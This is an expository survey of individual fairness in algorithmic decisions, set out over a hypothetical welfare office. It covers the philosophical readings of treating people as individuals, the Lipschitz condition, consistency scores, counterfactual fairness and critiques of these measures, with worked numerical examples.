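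Chiao thinks that courts should care more about how well a method finds the truth over many cases. Convicting all hundred prisoners would produce one wrong verdict, compared with 99 if all were acquitted. He adds that the evidence looks indiscriminate only because the suspects in the story are already limited to the prisoners in the yard. If the police had also suspected the 9,900 people in the nearby town, the rule "guilty if in the yard" would clear 9,900 of the 9,901 innocent people. Courts also accept some evidence of this kind, notably DNA matches, whose value depends on how rare a genetic profile is.

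This is a good argument against banning statistics from court, but it is a weak answer to the innocent prisoner. He can accept that the method is accurate and still object that refusing to join the attack made no difference to his verdict. Enoch and colleagues conclude from this that a prisoner who expects a conviction either way has less reason to obey the law. Chiao answers that people also obey for moral and social reasons, so the size of the effect will vary.

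### All judgement generalises

The no-generalising reading seems to explain these cases, because the court would convict Jones for what other prisoners did. Chiao tests that explanation with two bail decisions. In the first, an algorithm uses an arrestee's age, sex and alleged crime to predict whether they will miss a court date or offend before trial, and a judge follows its recommendation and orders detention. In the second, a judge without an algorithm considers the same three facts, along with the arrestee's demeanour, criminal record, unstable employment and drug problem, and also orders detention.

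The judge in the second decision is generalising too, even though that decision looks more individual. Unstable employment suggests a risk of absconding only if people without steady work abscond more often than others. The main difference is that researchers have checked the algorithm's generalisations against data, while the judge's come from personal experience and professional opinion.

If individual justice ruled out generalising, nobody would ever have received it, because even judgements based on eyewitness evidence rely on generalisations. A court believes a witness because people can usually recognise faces and remember them. A police officer who sees a car weaving between lanes infers that the driver is drunk because drivers who weave usually are. Even a caseworker who heard Ben's whole story would have to assume that people who lose their wages generally struggle to pay the rent.

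It would also condemn much innocent behaviour. Beeghly imagines a five-year-old who loses her mother in a supermarket and asks someone in an official-looking uniform for help. The child has judged a stranger by the group they appear to belong to, and she has done nothing wrong. Beeghly calls this the problem of absurdity.

A ban on group evidence can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), McCleskey, who was on death row in Georgia, presented statistics showing that killers of white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death than killers of black victims. As Chiao recounts, the Supreme Court upheld his sentence by five votes to four because the statistics didn't show that any official had discriminated against him personally.

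Generalising also connects individual justice with consistency. To sentence Shonubi in line with other couriers, a court has to decide which couriers he resembles. It could compare him with everyone who used the same airport, or only with those who also had a day job collecting tolls. Chiao argues that any such choice depends on some features and ignores the rest, so a court that refused to generalise couldn't treat like cases alike.

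The best reply is to concede all this and say that the wrong lies in being unresponsive. Jorgensen argues that statistical decisions can be highly personalised and still treat someone according to how others like him have behaved, instead of how he has acted. The sensitivity test shows that Ben's score would have been exactly the same if he had kept his job. The model's score depends on some facts about applicants, such as a third overdue bill, but it could not depend on the fact that mattered most.

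The same reply distinguishes the two bail decisions, even though the judge also generalises. Suppose the arrestee once missed a court date because of an emergency operation. A judge who hears this can stop treating the absence as a warning sign, whereas the algorithm has no input for the reason. But only a judge who listens has this advantage. One who detains everybody with a drug problem is no more responsive than the algorithm, and an algorithm with more inputs could respond to more facts.

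Responsiveness is therefore a matter of degree, and a decision-maker needs to know how much is enough. Jorgensen suggests that the more a decision harms someone, the more resilient our confidence in it must be, meaning that new information would be unlikely to change it. The office's confidence in refusing Ben was not resilient, since one sentence about his job would have overturned it. Liu and Liang (2021), in *What it means to respect individuality*, similarly give priority to individualised evidence, but only within limits. They would let a court rely on a witness in the bus case as long as the witness isn't much less reliable than the statistics.

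### Is there one right to be treated as an individual?

Lippert-Rasmussen defined what it is to treat someone as an individual, but he doesn't think that failing to do so is wrong in itself. He explains wrongful discrimination by the harm it does. According to Munch and Knudsen's *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Eidelson complained that his all-information definition turns a particular way of wronging a person into a general duty of "epistemic conscientiousness". In a related example from Beeghly, Fatima ignores available information about a cup in her cupboard. Under Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, she has failed to treat the cup as an individual, but she hasn't wronged it, so something else must explain why failing to treat a person as an individual can wrong them.

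Eidelson explains what it means to judge someone as an individual by appealing to autonomy, but Munch and Knudsen doubt that this captures individuality. Wrongfully locking somebody up disregards their autonomy without obviously disregarding their individuality. Munch and Knudsen suggest focusing instead on agency, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions behind what people do. On this view, a judgement based only on someone's race or sex fails to treat them as an individual because it ignores their agency.

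Beeghly tests whether a failure to treat people as individuals could explain everything wrong with stereotyping. She describes a man on a bus who passes a gay rights protest and silently thinks of the protesters as degenerates. He can't get off to talk to them, and his upbringing in a closed sect has kept better information from him. He may satisfy both the all-information definition and Eidelson's conditions, yet his judgement is plainly wrong. Beeghly concludes that the complaint "you didn't treat me as an individual" covers only some wrongful stereotyping, and that its force always depends on a deeper objection, such as disrespect.

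This resembles the emptiness objection to consistency, because "judge me as an individual" needs an account of which facts about me matter and why. But the demand isn't redundant once we have that account. Everyone at the office could agree that lost income should count and still fail to find out that Ben had lost income.

### Punishment and the limits of fairness reforms

The principle applies most strongly where the state punishes people. Schmidt and colleagues discuss Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison after a program called COMPAS rated him likely to reoffend. Much criticism of COMPAS has concerned its accuracy and its unequal error rates for black and white defendants. Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"* (2025), argues that reforms aimed at those faults do not protect the right to be treated as an individual.

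Suppose two people commit identical burglaries that deserve two years in prison, but one gets a third year because a program rates that person as likely to commit another. Even if developers improve the program until its error rates are the same for every racial group, the person with the high score still serves an extra year for a burglary that hasn't happened.

Sabera starts from Eidelson's two conditions and argues that negative retributivism satisfies them best. This theory holds that only the guilty may be punished, and never more than they deserve. Sentences must be proportionate to the crime as well as fair, and a prediction about future crimes isn't part of what someone deserves for a past one. Sabera would therefore keep individual predictions out of punishment and policing, but let governments use algorithms to study the causes of crime.

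Sabera thinks Jorgensen's conditions don't go far enough. Someone who grew up in a heavily policed area is more likely to have friends with arrest records, so a defendant's friendships are less under their control than they may seem. Sabera also objects to Jorgensen's suggestion that prediction may be acceptable for white-collar crime, because fraudsters could then face harsher treatment than violent offenders. That is a serious problem if the predictions lengthen sentences, but less so if they only help investigators choose which accounts to audit, since an audit isn't a punishment.

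The argument depends on negative retributivism, and a judge who thinks sentences should also protect the public could reject it. But that judge would still need to justify adding a year for a predicted crime, and equal error rates wouldn't justify it. Sabera's argument also doesn't apply directly to the welfare office, which isn't punishing Ben for anything.

### Which readings remain plausible

The reading that rules out generalising fails, because every judge and caseworker relies on generalisations. The other four are still plausible, but for different kinds of decision. The conduct reading is strongest in criminal trials and sentencing, where the state must justify how it treats a responsible agent. Jorgensen's reading adds a limit on how the state may distribute suspicion and other burdens among people who have done nothing wrong.

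For a decision like Ben's, the all-information and equity readings are the most useful, but only in combination. The office has to ask Ben about his circumstances to learn about his parent, and it needs the power to make an exception if that information is to help him. Together, the two readings require the office to take reasonable steps to learn the relevant facts about an applicant, and to let those facts change the result even when that means departing from the usual rule.

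This also affects Binns's claim that individual fairness reflects individual justice only superficially. He argues that individually fair models still generalise, which is true, but so does even the most attentive human judge. His claim is a specific criticism of the metrics only if it holds under an interpretation of individual justice that somebody could satisfy.

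## What do individual fairness metrics calculate?

The best-known individual fairness metric began with a concern about credit-card advertising. In 2010 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a tracking network was sorting website visitors into 66 market segments, and that the bank Capital One used these segments to decide which cards to show them. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011, published at a conference in 2012), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues worried that such a system could steer members of minorities towards worse offers. They argued that statistical parity, though it seems to prevent this, isn't enough.

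In the earlier example, an office receives 400 applications from the city and 100 from the countryside. Suppose that 30% of each group are in serious hardship. The office studies the city applications carefully and approves the 120 people in the greatest need, but it picks 30 rural applicants at random. Parity is still perfect because the office approves 30% of each group, but on average only 9 of the 30 rural grants go to people in serious hardship. The other 21 rural applicants in hardship get nothing. Dwork and colleagues add that choosing "random members" of a group gives the whole group a bad track record. The next year, the office may see that 21 rural grants went to people who were not in serious hardship and conclude that rural applicants seldom need the money.

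An organisation can also satisfy parity but overlook a group's best candidates by accident. Dwork and colleagues imagine one culture that steers its most talented students towards engineering and another that steers them towards finance. An employer who recruits finance students from both cultures at equal rates satisfies parity but misses the most talented students in the first, because the employer ignores which group people belong to.

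### The Lipschitz condition

Their alternative applies to pairs of people instead of groups. For every two people *x* and *y*, it requires that

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *M* is the decision procedure, and *M*(*x*) is the set of chances it gives *x*, such as a 42% chance of approval and a 58% chance of refusal.
- *d* is the similarity metric. It gives each pair of people a number for how different they are with respect to the task, here from 0 for no relevant difference to 1 for the greatest possible difference.
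- *D* measures how far apart two sets of chances are.

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It limits how quickly treatment can change as people become less alike. The idea predates the 2011 paper. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) finds it in work by Duivesteijn and Feelders from 2008.

One choice for *D* is the total variation distance, which adds up the differences between the two people's chances of each outcome and halves the sum. Suppose the office ran a lottery in which each applicant's score was their chance of a grant. Ana would have a 0.42 chance of approval and a 0.58 chance of refusal, and Cora would have 0.51 and 0.49. Both differences are 0.09, so half their sum is also 0.09. With only two outcomes, *D* always equals the difference between the two people's chances of approval.

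Now suppose that *d*(Ana, Cora) = 0.10. Ana and Ben have identical files, so an office that calculates *d* from its form must put them at distance 0, and Ben is then as far from Cora as Ana is. (Dwork and colleagues expressly allow two different people to be at distance 0.)

| Pair | Distance, *d* | Gap in treatment, lottery | Gap in treatment, cut-off of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |
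| Ana and Cora | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Ben and Cora | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1 |

The lottery meets the condition because no pair's gap exceeds the distance between them. The cut-off fails because it is certain to refuse Ana, at 0.42, and approve Cora, at 0.51. This makes the gap between them 1, which is ten times what the condition allows. Ana and Ben meet the condition under both rules.

Dwork and colleagues also consider a second version of *D*, which uses the ratio between two people's chances instead of the difference. Cora's chance of approval in the lottery is about 1.21 times Ana's, so this version of *D* is the natural logarithm of 1.21, which is 0.19. That is more than 0.10, although the office would probably have set its distances on another scale if it had meant to use ratios. Under the cut-off, one of them is certain to be approved and the other has no chance, so the ratio is infinite and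 no finite distance between them would be large enough to allow it.

Many procedures can satisfy the condition. For example, an office that gave everybody the same chance would always satisfy it, whatever the distances. Dwork and colleagues therefore add a loss function, which measures how bad each outcome is for the decision-maker. They then look for the procedure with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition, which a computer can find efficiently by linear programming.

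With three applicants, the best solution can be found by hand. Suppose the office wants to pay only Cora, and counts a loss of 1 for refusing her and 1 each for paying Ana or Ben. Let *p* be Ana's chance of a grant. Ben's must also be *p*, and Cora's can be at most *p* + 0.10. The expected loss is then at least 2*p* + 1 − (*p* + 0.10) = *p* + 0.90, which is lowest when *p* = 0. Ana and Ben then have no chance of a grant, and Cora, who would have been certain of one under the cut-off, has a chance of one in ten. If the office counted refusing Cora as a greater loss than paying both Ana and Ben, the best solution would give Ana and Ben a chance of 0.90 each and Cora a chance of 1.

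Dwork and colleagues distrusted the companies making the decisions, and expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation, rather than the office, to supply the similarity metric *d* and publish it for debate. They described finding such a metric as one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and critics have focused on it ever since.

### Why yes-or-no rules fail

Ben-David and colleagues point out that over a connected range of possible applicants, a yes-or-no rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition only if it gives everyone the same answer. A connected range has no gaps, so one can get from any possible applicant to any other through a series of tiny changes. Ana and Cora's failed test therefore has little to do with where the office put its cut-off.

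They state the result without proof, but the proof is short. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the rule approves *x* and 0 if it refuses. Their condition is |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L* × *d*(*x*, *y*), where *L* is a fixed positive number that sets how strict the condition is. This is slightly more general than Dwork and colleagues' version, which has *L* = 1.

1. Suppose a rule refuses one possible applicant and approves another.
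2. Since the range has no gaps, we can line up possible applicants from the refused one to the approved one so that the distance between each person and the next is less than 1/*L*.
3. The line begins with a refusal and ends with an approval, so somewhere along it two people standing next to each other get opposite decisions.
4. Their decisions differ by 1. But they are less than 1/*L* apart, so the condition allows their decisions to differ only by less than 1.
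5. The rule therefore breaks the condition. A rule that gives everyone the same answer never does, because the gap in treatment is always 0.

In the office's model, someone with two overdue bills reaches a score of 0.50 when rent takes 43⅓% of their income. If the distance between two such people is the difference in their rent shares, applicants at 43.3% and 43.4% are only 0.001 apart, but the office refuses the first and pays the second. With *L* = 1,000 this pair would pass, but a pair at 43.33% and 43.34% would not. However large *L* is, some closer pair would still fail.

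The result concerns all possible applicants, but a list of actual applicants has gaps. A yes-or-no rule could satisfy the condition on such a list, with *L* = 1, if every approved applicant were at the maximum distance of 1 from every refused one. That would be unusual among applicants for a hardship grant. The proof also wouldn't apply to a rule that used only the number of overdue bills, since bills come in whole numbers, but Ana and Cora, who are 0.10 apart, would still violate the condition.

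Lotteries can meet the condition because it applies to people's chances, even though two people with equal chances can get different results. But the lottery has to be fine-grained. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) considers a decision-maker who picks at random from a finite set of yes-or-no rules. Suppose the office has ten rules and picks one at random each morning. If even one rule approves some possible applicants and refuses others, two almost identical people on either side of its boundary would get opposite answers on at least one morning in ten. More rules make this rarer, but no finite number eliminates it.

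### Measuring the condition on real records

An auditor who wants a number as well as a pass or fail can divide each pair's gap in treatment by the distance between the two people. The largest ratio is the smallest *L* for which the system passes on those records. For Ana and Cora, the ratio is 0.09 ÷ 0.10 = 0.9 with the lottery and 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 with the cut-off.

Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, use this measure but replace the largest ratio with the 99th percentile, because a single unusual pair can make the maximum unstable. They count a model as individually fair if the result is 1 or less. The 99th percentile is reasonable for comparing models, but it can hide inconsistent treatment of one person. A hundred applicants form 4,950 pairs, so it ignores roughly the 49 pairs with the highest ratios. Each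 applicant belongs to 99 pairs, so those 49 could all involve the same applicant.

Other recent work applies the 2011 definition beyond grants and loans, and not always to decisions about people. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) applies it to multiple-choice medical questions, where the "individuals" are pairs of a question and one possible answer, and similar pairs should get similar predictions. *Measuring Individual User Fairness* applies it to recommender systems, where the difference in how well the recommendations serve two users must not exceed the distance between their profiles.

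Checking every pair of people takes a lot of computing, because 10,000 applicants form almost 50 million pairs. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), which audits how anonymising data affects fairness, compares each person only with a few of the people most like them. If each applicant were compared with five others, there would be 50,000 comparisons.

### The nearest-neighbour consistency score

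Another common measure, "consistency", starts from those nearest neighbours. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) wanted to re-encode people's records in a way that hid their membership of a protected group but kept most of the other information. They used consistency to check whether similar people still got similar decisions. This numerical measure is different from the moral principle of the same name.

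In the form that researchers now generally use, the score is one minus the average gap between a person's decision and the mean decision of their *k* nearest neighbours:

score = 1 − (1/*n*) × Σ |*ŷ*ᵢ − mean of *ŷ* over the *k* nearest neighbours of *i*|

Here *n* is the number of people, *ŷ*ᵢ is the decision about person *i* (1 for approval, 0 for refusal), and Σ means the sum over everyone. With three applicants and *k* = 2, each person's neighbours are the other two.

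| Applicant | Decision | Neighbours' decisions | Neighbours' mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | Ben 0, Cora 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ben | 0 | Ana 0, Cora 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Cora | 1 | Ana 0, Ben 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gaps add up to 2, so the average gap is 2/3 and the consistency score is 1/3. A score of 1 would mean that everyone's decision matched their neighbours' mean. If the formula uses the model's scores instead of the decisions, the gaps shrink to 0.045, 0.045 and 0.09, and the consistency score rises to 0.94. An office could therefore report either 33% or 94% consistency for the same three people.

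The same decisions can produce different scores depending on the formula, so someone reading an audit would need to know which program calculated the score. The formula printed in Zemel and colleagues' paper uses the sum of the neighbours' decisions where it should probably use the mean, and it gives 1/2 for Ana, Ben and Cora. With *k* = 2, it would also give 1/2 if the office approved everyone, which can't be what they intended. The documentation of AIF360, a widely known toolkit of fairness measures, uses the mean, but an older version of its code counts each person as one of their own neighbours. Ana's two nearest neighbours are then Ana and Ben, who received the same decision, and the score rises to 5/6. The code of fairdo, another library, leaves the person out and gives 1/3.

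Averaging can also obscure what happens to individuals, as Pérez-Peralta and colleagues acknowledge, though they still use the measure because it is simple. Waller and colleagues (2025) therefore looked at each person's gap separately. The *Individual Consistency eXplorer (icx) Python Package*, released alongside a 2025 demonstration paper, lets users decide how to measure similarity, calculates five summary measures, and shows a chosen person next to the people most like them.

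In *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, Zhao and Ng (2026) extend the individual gap by giving closer neighbours more weight in the average and by using the gaps in training as well as in auditing. Their training procedure minimises the model's prediction error plus a penalty equal to the average squared gap multiplied by a number the developer chooses. A larger number makes the model's predictions agree more closely with their neighbourhood averages but may reduce accuracy.

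They also prove how this measure relates to the Lipschitz condition. Suppose the condition holds with *L* = 1 for everyone within a distance of 0.10 of each other, and only people that close count as neighbours. Then each neighbour's prediction is within 0.10 of Ana's, so the average of those predictions is too, and her gap can't exceed 0.10. A small gap doesn't guarantee that the condition holds, because differences can cancel. If someone scores 0.50 and their two equally close neighbours score 0.10 and 0.90, their gap is 0, even though each neighbour's score differs from theirs by 0.40.

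A gap of 0 can also mean that a person had nobody to be compared with. In Zhao and Ng's method, an applicant with no sufficiently similar neighbours is compared only with themselves and automatically gets a perfect result. Zhao and Ng therefore report how many people have neighbours other than themselves alongside the fairness results. They also warn that a person's gap depends on who else is in the data, so it can change even if the prediction about that person stays the same.

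### Merit instead of similarity

In 2016, Matthew Joseph and colleagues proposed a different kind of individual fairness, called meritocratic or merit-based fairness. It forbids a decision-maker to prefer a less qualified person to a more qualified one. Ben-David and colleagues describe its inputs as an order of merit and the decisions. For a yes-or-no outcome, the natural order ranks people by the true probability that someone with their features qualifies.

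If the office's scores are accurate, paying Cora and refusing Ana passes this test, because Cora is more likely to be in serious hardship. Paying Ana and refusing Cora would fail it. The size of the difference in merit doesn't matter, so a sharp cut-off is acceptable under this test but not under the Lipschitz condition. The test also identifies who has a grievance, whereas a violation of the Lipschitz condition shows only that two similar people got different decisions, not which of them the office treated badly.

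The difficulty is that an office has only estimates of the order of merit. Merit here is a function of the recorded features, so Ana and Ben are equally qualified by definition.

In 2025, Ben-David and colleagues suggested a related test that needs only features and decisions. To pass, the office must approve any applicant whose features lie between those of people it approved. For example, the office would pay someone with three overdue bills who spends 30% of their income on rent, and someone with one overdue bill who spends 60%, since both score 0.51. It must therefore also pay someone halfway between, with two overdue bills and 45% of income spent on rent, and it does, because that person scores 0.51 too. Any model that adds up weighted features and applies one cut-off will pass, since a person in between gets a score in between, but more complicated models may fail.

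### Counterfactual fairness

Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced counterfactual fairness in 2017. A decision about someone is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different social group, such as another sex or race. The calculation compares people with imagined versions of themselves, not with other applicants, so it needs a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about what influences what, instead of a similarity metric.

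Changing "female" to "male" on the form isn't enough, because a person's sex may have affected the other answers. Suppose employers in the area pay women less, and according to the causal model a man otherwise in Cora's position would spend 20% of his income on rent instead of 30%. His score would be 0.06 + 0.27 + 0.12 = 0.45, and the office would refuse him. The decision about Cora is therefore not counterfactually fair, even though it went in her favour. If Ana were a man, her score would fall from 0.42 to 0.36. The office would refuse her in both cases, so the decision about her is counterfactually fair, although her score is not.

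Nobody can observe Cora as a man, so the answer is only as reliable as the causal model. If a different model put the man's rent at 29% of his income, he would score 0.504 and get the grant, and the decision about Cora would pass.

### Learning the similarity metric from people

Learned metrics are attempts to supply the distance *d* that the Lipschitz condition needs. Dwork and colleagues had already suggested asking a panel of experts how different two people are, and wondered how few questions would be enough. A thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs, far too many for any panel to judge, so a program has to estimate most of the distances from a small number of answers.

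They proposed judging the estimates by their worst distortion, the largest factor by which an estimated distance is too big or too small. Even a fairly modest distortion can change the result. If the panel would have put Ana and Cora 0.10 apart and the program may be wrong by up to a factor of two, its estimate could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.20. The lottery's gap of 0.09 would fail if the estimate were 0.05 and pass if it were 0.20.

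Later researchers tried several kinds of input. Zemel and colleagues let the training procedure set how much weight each feature gets in the distance, without asking people. Ilvento (2019) used human judgements. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) replaced numerical distances with a graph linking people whom the decision-maker should treat as similar. This is easier for the judges, who only need to say whether two people are comparable. Graphs remain common. Zhao and Ng build theirs from recorded features, as do Pérez-Peralta and colleagues.

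Ben-David and colleagues are sceptical of learning a metric from experts, because people find it hard to quantify similarity and the methods often require a rough idea in advance of what kind of metric to look for. They also complain that practitioners often use whatever distance is easily available without arguing that it captures what matters for the task. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues, for instance, use straight-line distance between feature vectors "for simplicity", though they note that a faithful choice would require deep knowledge of the particular use.

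## Does a good score show that like cases were treated alike?

An office that refuses every applicant satisfies the Lipschitz condition, because the condition always allows treating everybody the same. The office would also get a perfect nearest-neighbour consistency score.

### Refusing everyone

*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) uses two such cases against researchers who claim that individual fairness is the correct definition of fairness. In "Universal Rejection", a system that advises a college on admissions recommends rejecting everyone. Similar people get similar treatment, but applicants who would have done well at the college have an obvious complaint. In "High Risk", developers build a program that gives similar defendants similar scores for their risk of reoffending, then raise everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason. The gaps between defendants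 haven't changed, so the program still passes. Anyone can produce more such cases by taking a system that passes and making everyone's result worse by the same unjustified amount.

One reply is that these decisions are unjust, or simply bad, but not unfair. Fleisher answers that on John Rawls's influential theory justice is fairness, and that many accounts of fairness require decision-makers to be able to justify how they treat people. He also thinks nobody would correct a rejected applicant who called the college unfair. This won't persuade someone who, like Ben-David and colleagues, reserves the word "fairness" for comparisons between people. But Fleisher's last answer doesn't depend on how we define the word. If it is perfectly fair to refuse everyone for no reason, then learning that a system is fair tells us very little about whether anyone should use it.

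Universal Rejection is a weaker objection to the measure as a test of consistency, because the college did treat like applicants alike. Its mistake was to treat unlike applicants alike as well, which Aristotle's rule of proportion forbids and the Lipschitz condition allows. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, describes an "inverse Lipschitz condition" that would rule this out by requiring people's treatment to differ by at least as much as the people do. Under both conditions together, the difference in treatment between any two people would have to equal the distance between them. Universal Rejection would then fail, but High Risk would still pass, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the differences between scores.

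### The judgement inside the metric

More seriously, somebody has to decide who is similar before anyone can calculate a score. Fleisher compares two universities that use a program to pick applicants who will succeed. One university's program has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants. Its predictions are accurate because racism at the university and among employers holds back the Black students who are admitted. The other university adds points to Black applicants' test scores because the test may be biased and these applicants have usually had less help preparing for it. Its program learns to admit more of them.

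Race affects the results at both universities, and we could write a similarity metric for each under which its program passes. The emptiness objection therefore applies here too, because we can't use the Lipschitz condition to determine which use of race is fair. Fleisher considers the reply that a metric is still useful for collecting many moral judgements in one place, so that we can use the condition to find where a system departs from them. He finds this promising, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the condition defines fairness.

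Binns gives an example of how much can depend on the judgement of which applicants are similar. A college admissions panel decides that applicants from group A face adversity that lowers their scores on the SAT, an American entrance test, by an average of 100 points. It therefore treats an applicant from group A with 1500 points as similar to an applicant from group B with 1600. A panel that thought group B scored higher only because its members chose to study harder would compare the raw scores.

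Suppose both panels count each 100 points of difference as a distance of 0.10, and the college's system gives the applicant with 1600 points a chance of admission 0.08 higher than the other applicant's. With the same system and applicants, the audit is a pass under the raw metric, where the two applicants are 0.10 apart, but a fail under the adjusted metric, where the distance between them is 0.

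Binns argues that group measures can express the same two opinions about why groups differ:

| Assumed reason for the difference between groups | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Raw similarity metric | Equal calibration |
| Unjust social structures | Similarity metric adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

The rows correspond to two worldviews that Sorelle Friedler and colleagues described in 2016. As Binns explains, they distinguished the qualities a college would like to judge, such as self-control, from the imperfect measurements it has, such as answers to a questionnaire. "What you see is what you get" is the assumption that the measurements reflect the qualities accurately. "We're all equal" is the assumption that any difference between the groups' measurements comes from structural bias, which distorts the distances between people from different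 groups. The panel can't use the test scores to find out which assumption is correct, because the assumptions differ on whether those scores are accurate. Bias could also explain only part of the difference, or group A could be the better qualified group once the panel had fully allowed for the bias.

### Do individual and group fairness conflict?

Many researchers treat individual and group fairness as rivals and look for the best compromise. Binns thinks the two don't conflict in principle. People who describe a conflict are usually comparing a raw similarity metric with statistical parity. These are in opposite corners of the table because they also rest on different assumptions about why the groups differ, and the real disagreement is about those assumptions. Comparing an adjusted metric with equal calibration raises the same disagreement, but with the individual and group measures on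 swapped sides. Group measures can also conflict with each other, as equal error rates and calibration did in the dispute over COMPAS. On Binns's view, an applicant with 1600 points who loses a place to someone with 1500 has to challenge the panel's assumption about adversity, because the scores alone don't settle whether the decision was fair.

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, take the opposite view. They call individual and group fairness conflicting understandings of fairness, and say that the debate is about values, particularly how much the experiences of individual people should matter.

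Two measures from the same row of the table can disagree, even though they are supposed to express the same worldview. The raw metric and calibration are an example. Suppose that 30% of rural applicants to the welfare office are in serious hardship, and that the office gives every rural applicant a score of 0.30 without reading the forms. City applicants get their usual scores, which are calibrated. The rural scores are calibrated too, because 30% of the rural applicants who get 0.30 are in hardship. But a rural applicant whose form is identical to Cora's gets 0.30 and is refused, while Cora gets 0.51 and the grant. The raw metric puts the two at distance 0, so the office fails the individual measure while passing the group measure. The measures in the other row can also disagree, as when the office in the earlier example achieved statistical parity by choosing rural applicants at random.

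The example is consistent with Binns's claim that no moral principle forces a choice between the families, since the office could satisfy both measures by reading the rural forms. It also supports Jacobs and Wallach's narrower point that a group measure can give a perfect result while one person has a strong complaint of inconsistency. This can happen even when people agree on a worldview.

An adjusted metric has a related weakness. The 100 points are an average for group A, so an applicant from that group whose parents paid for a private tutor gets them, while an applicant from group B who worked nights to support a family does not. The panel could adjust for tutoring and night work instead, but only if it knew about them. Jacobs and Wallach doubt that any practical metric could capture everything relevant to how similar two people are, since some of it is subjective or personal.

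### Biased judges and values that don't add up

Fleisher objects to using people's judgments of how similar two applicants are in place of a theory, because human judges have biases, often without knowing it, and adding more judges doesn't help if they share the same bias.

Suppose a rural and a city applicant are really 0.05 apart. If the judges' errors are random, some will say 0.02 and others 0.08, and the average of many answers will be close to 0.05. If most judges underestimate rural hardship, their answers might average 0.15, and asking a thousand more people would not correct the error. The office could then give the rural applicant a chance 0.14 lower than the city applicant's and still pass.

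Fleisher accepts that ethics needs human judgement. He recommends using group measures as well, because a bias that nobody notices in single comparisons may show up in the totals. This is sensible, so the objection counts more against relying on a learned metric alone than against learning one.

His remaining objection would apply even to unbiased judges. A university must choose between Bridget and Claire, who have the same school grades and SAT scores of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for a charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The committee values both community and intellectual achievement, and it can't decide. Then Claire retakes the test and gets 1320. The committee may reasonably remain undecided, but if it had considered the two exactly equal, the extra 20 points would have put Claire ahead. Fleisher concludes that at least some of the committee's values are incommensurable,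 meaning that no common scale measures them.

He then tries to place the applicants at distances from Alice, an ideal applicant:

1. The committee can't choose between Bridget and Claire with 1300 points, so they are equally far from Alice.
2. It can't choose between Bridget and Claire with 1320 points either, so these two are also equally far from Alice.
3. Claire's application is better with 1320 points than with 1300, so the retake has brought her closer to Alice.

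The first two statements imply that the retake made no difference to Claire's distance, which contradicts the third, so no set of numbers can make all three true.

The step from "can't choose" to "equally far" is weak, because the story itself shows that people can be unable to choose between two applicants without thinking them equal. Fleisher could answer that unequal distances would misrepresent the committee too, because they would place one applicant nearer the ideal than the other. That is true, but the Lipschitz condition doesn't require a ranking, only a limit on how differently the university may treat two people. The committee could put Bridget and Claire 0.02 apart, admit that the figure is rough, and give them nearly equal chances. So incommensurable values don't make the condition useless, but they do make a pass less precise than it looks from the numbers.

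### Unfair systems that pass

Even if everyone accepts the metric, a system can satisfy the Lipschitz condition and still treat people badly. Räz (2023) proves this with several constructions in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*. Dwork and colleagues, who proposed the condition, had shown that an organisation can manipulate its decisions without failing statistical parity, and Räz shows that much the same is true of the Lipschitz condition.

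One of his constructions is a "folding map". The earlier lottery, in which each applicant's score is their chance of a grant, can illustrate it. Farid and Gwen also spend 30% of their income on rent, but Farid has four overdue bills and Gwen has five, so they score 0.60 and 0.69. The metric counts each bill as a distance of 0.10. Since each bill adds only 0.09 to the score, every pair passes.

Someone at the office now changes the scores as follows:

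- Scores up to 0.42 stay the same.
- A score between 0.42 and 0.60 becomes 0.84 minus the old score.
- A score above 0.60 falls by 0.36.

| Applicant | Overdue bills | Old chance | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Cora | 3 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Farid | 4 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Gwen | 5 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

Ana, who has the fewest overdue bills, now has the best chance of a grant, while Farid's chance has fallen by more than half. Yet every pair still passes. Neighbours in the table are 0.10 apart, and their chances still differ by 0.09. Ana and Gwen are 0.30 apart, and their chances also differ by only 0.09. Like folding a strip of paper, the change can bring two people's chances closer together but can't move them further apart.

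The fold can also hurt one group more than another. Suppose every rural applicant had Farid's old score of 0.60, while half of the city applicants scored 0.42 and the other half 0.78. Before the fold, the average chance was 0.60 in both groups. After the fold, every rural applicant has a chance of 0.24 and every city applicant 0.42.

Räz acknowledges that this works only if the groups' scores are distributed differently, and that it also harms people outside the targeted group who have similar scores. An auditor could find the fold by checking the order of the scores, since people with more overdue bills now rank below people with fewer. But that check would miss a gentler change. If the office gave 0.42 to everyone who had scored between 0.42 and 0.60, and took 0.18 from everyone above that range, nobody would move ahead of anyone else. The rural average would fall to 0.42 and the city average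 only to 0.51. Räz thinks such changes could happen without bad intent, for instance when developers sort scores into risk bands.

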